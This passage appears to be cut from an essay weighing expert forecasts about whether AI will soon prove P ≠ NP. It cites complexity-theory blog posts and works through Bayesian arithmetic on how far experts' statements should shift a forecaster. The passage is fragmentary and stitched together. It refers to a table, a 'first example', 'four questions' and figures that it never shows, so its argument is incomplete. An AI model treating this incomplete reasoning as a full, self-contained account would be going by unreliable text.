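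The fact that a problem needs new methods is a weaker reason than it used to be to expect a long wait for a solution. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes how OpenAI's models showed that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. The models took an entirely different approach from the one he had assumed, which was a cleverer search for a larger example.

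A single proof can rule out infinitely many algorithms, which also weakens the argument about every possible algorithm. A reader of Fortnow's blog gave the example of the simple proof that no program can decide whether any given program will ever stop. Another reader replied that ruling out only the fast algorithms is much harder.

Aaronson changed his mind because of two results. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. It shows that no fast method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The next day OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two such tables grows roughly as the size to the power 9/4, and no slower. Aaronson had never expected a limit of that kind to be much easier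 to prove than P ≠ NP itself.

These results are good evidence that experts misjudge which problems are within reach. They are weaker evidence that a proof of P ≠ NP will come next, because both results are about arithmetic steps rather than all possible programs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that nobody knows whether the proof about VP and VNP has any bearing on P versus NP.

Fortnow's long-range prediction about P versus NP carries little information for a different reason, which is that it hasn't changed in response to later results. He made it in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), also in June, when he saw a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial puzzles that AI was solving and the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that include P versus NP. On 1 September he and Gasarch agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium problem for a while.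 Gasarch (2026) recalls in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that OpenAI announced a solution to one a week later. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Fortnow's prediction is therefore close to the top row of the table, where the expert says "decades" whatever happens.

In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, Lance Fortnow admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years. He wrote that he had given up predicting what it would prove next, except in the case of P versus NP.

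Aaronson's statement is the rarer kind, from someone who had never said it before. But he wrote it in the excitement of an extraordinary week, after new papers had come out during dinner, and "not far" doesn't specify a date. There is also no record of how often his intuitions have been right.

With invented numbers again, suppose a forecaster gives a proof a 50% chance within ten years. Suppose also that Fortnow would say what he said in 90% of the cases where a proof is that close and 95% of the others, and that Aaronson would say what he said in 30% and 20%. Fortnow's statement lowers the forecaster's estimate from 50% to 49%, and Aaronson's then raises it to 59%. A forecaster who started at 20% would end at only 26%. Even these figures overstate the combined effect, because they treat the two statements as independent when both men are reacting to the same papers.

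The starting point therefore matters much more than either expert. It should come from the record of what AI has proved, which is hard to interpret. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October, but a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models failed to solve. In June, Fortnow thought there were hundreds of failures for every proof.

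A commenter on Fortnow's December post made the best case for starting with a high estimate. The commenter argued that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so being sure that it will fail is like being sure that people would fail for centuries. This assumes that success depends on the amount of research, but the problem may need an idea that more of the same work would not produce. Still, AI went from combinatorial puzzles to the Riemann hypothesis in about six months, which makes "not in my lifetime" very hard to defend as a near-certainty. Aaronson's expectation looks more reasonable than Fortnow's, mainly because of the results Aaronson cites rather than how strongly he feels.

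In June, Fortnow also named two problems that should be vastly simpler than P versus NP and predicted that anyone who tried them would fail. One is to prove that satisfiability, a standard problem in logic, has no algorithm whose running time grows only with the square of the input's length. AI solutions to these problems would count against his view long before anyone settled P versus NP.

### Objections

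The history of neural text and code makes it easy to doubt sceptics, because the outcome is now known. Someone who had studied household robots or driverless cars instead might have concluded that the sceptics were wise. That is a fair criticism of taking the 70% and 90% from this history. It is a weaker criticism of asking the four questions separately, which would also have meant discounting Hinton's date for radiology. David Parnas's 1985 forecast about missile-defence software is a useful check. It was right, and he based it on what such software had to do and on his own experience of building a similar system, which are the kinds of grounds on which practitioners deserve trust. P versus NP is an even fairer test, because it is unsolved and so nobody can choose it for its outcome.

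Only a handful of practitioners made specific predictions with deadlines before 2022, too few to estimate how well they distinguish capabilities that are close from those that are decades away. But a forecaster who doesn't know how good practitioners are shouldn't assume that they are bad. Suppose they are equally likely to say "decades" about 70% of the capabilities that are close or about only 20%. The average is 45%, so hearing "decades" lowers the forecaster's probability that a capability is close from 30% to 18%, rather than to 25% as in the first example. The small record is therefore a reason to give practitioners somewhat more weight than the first example suggests, and to start collecting predictions with deadlines.

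The most practical worry about discounting experts is that people will believe salesmen instead, but the same arithmetic applies to salesmen. If a company's founder says "within five years" about 90% of the capabilities that are less than ten years away and 80% of the others, hearing it should raise a 30% estimate that a capability is less than ten years away to only 33%. The founder may also know less than a practitioner about what the product gets wrong and what customers need. A buyer can ignore an engineer's forecast for 2036 and still take the engineer's reports of the software's current faults very seriously.
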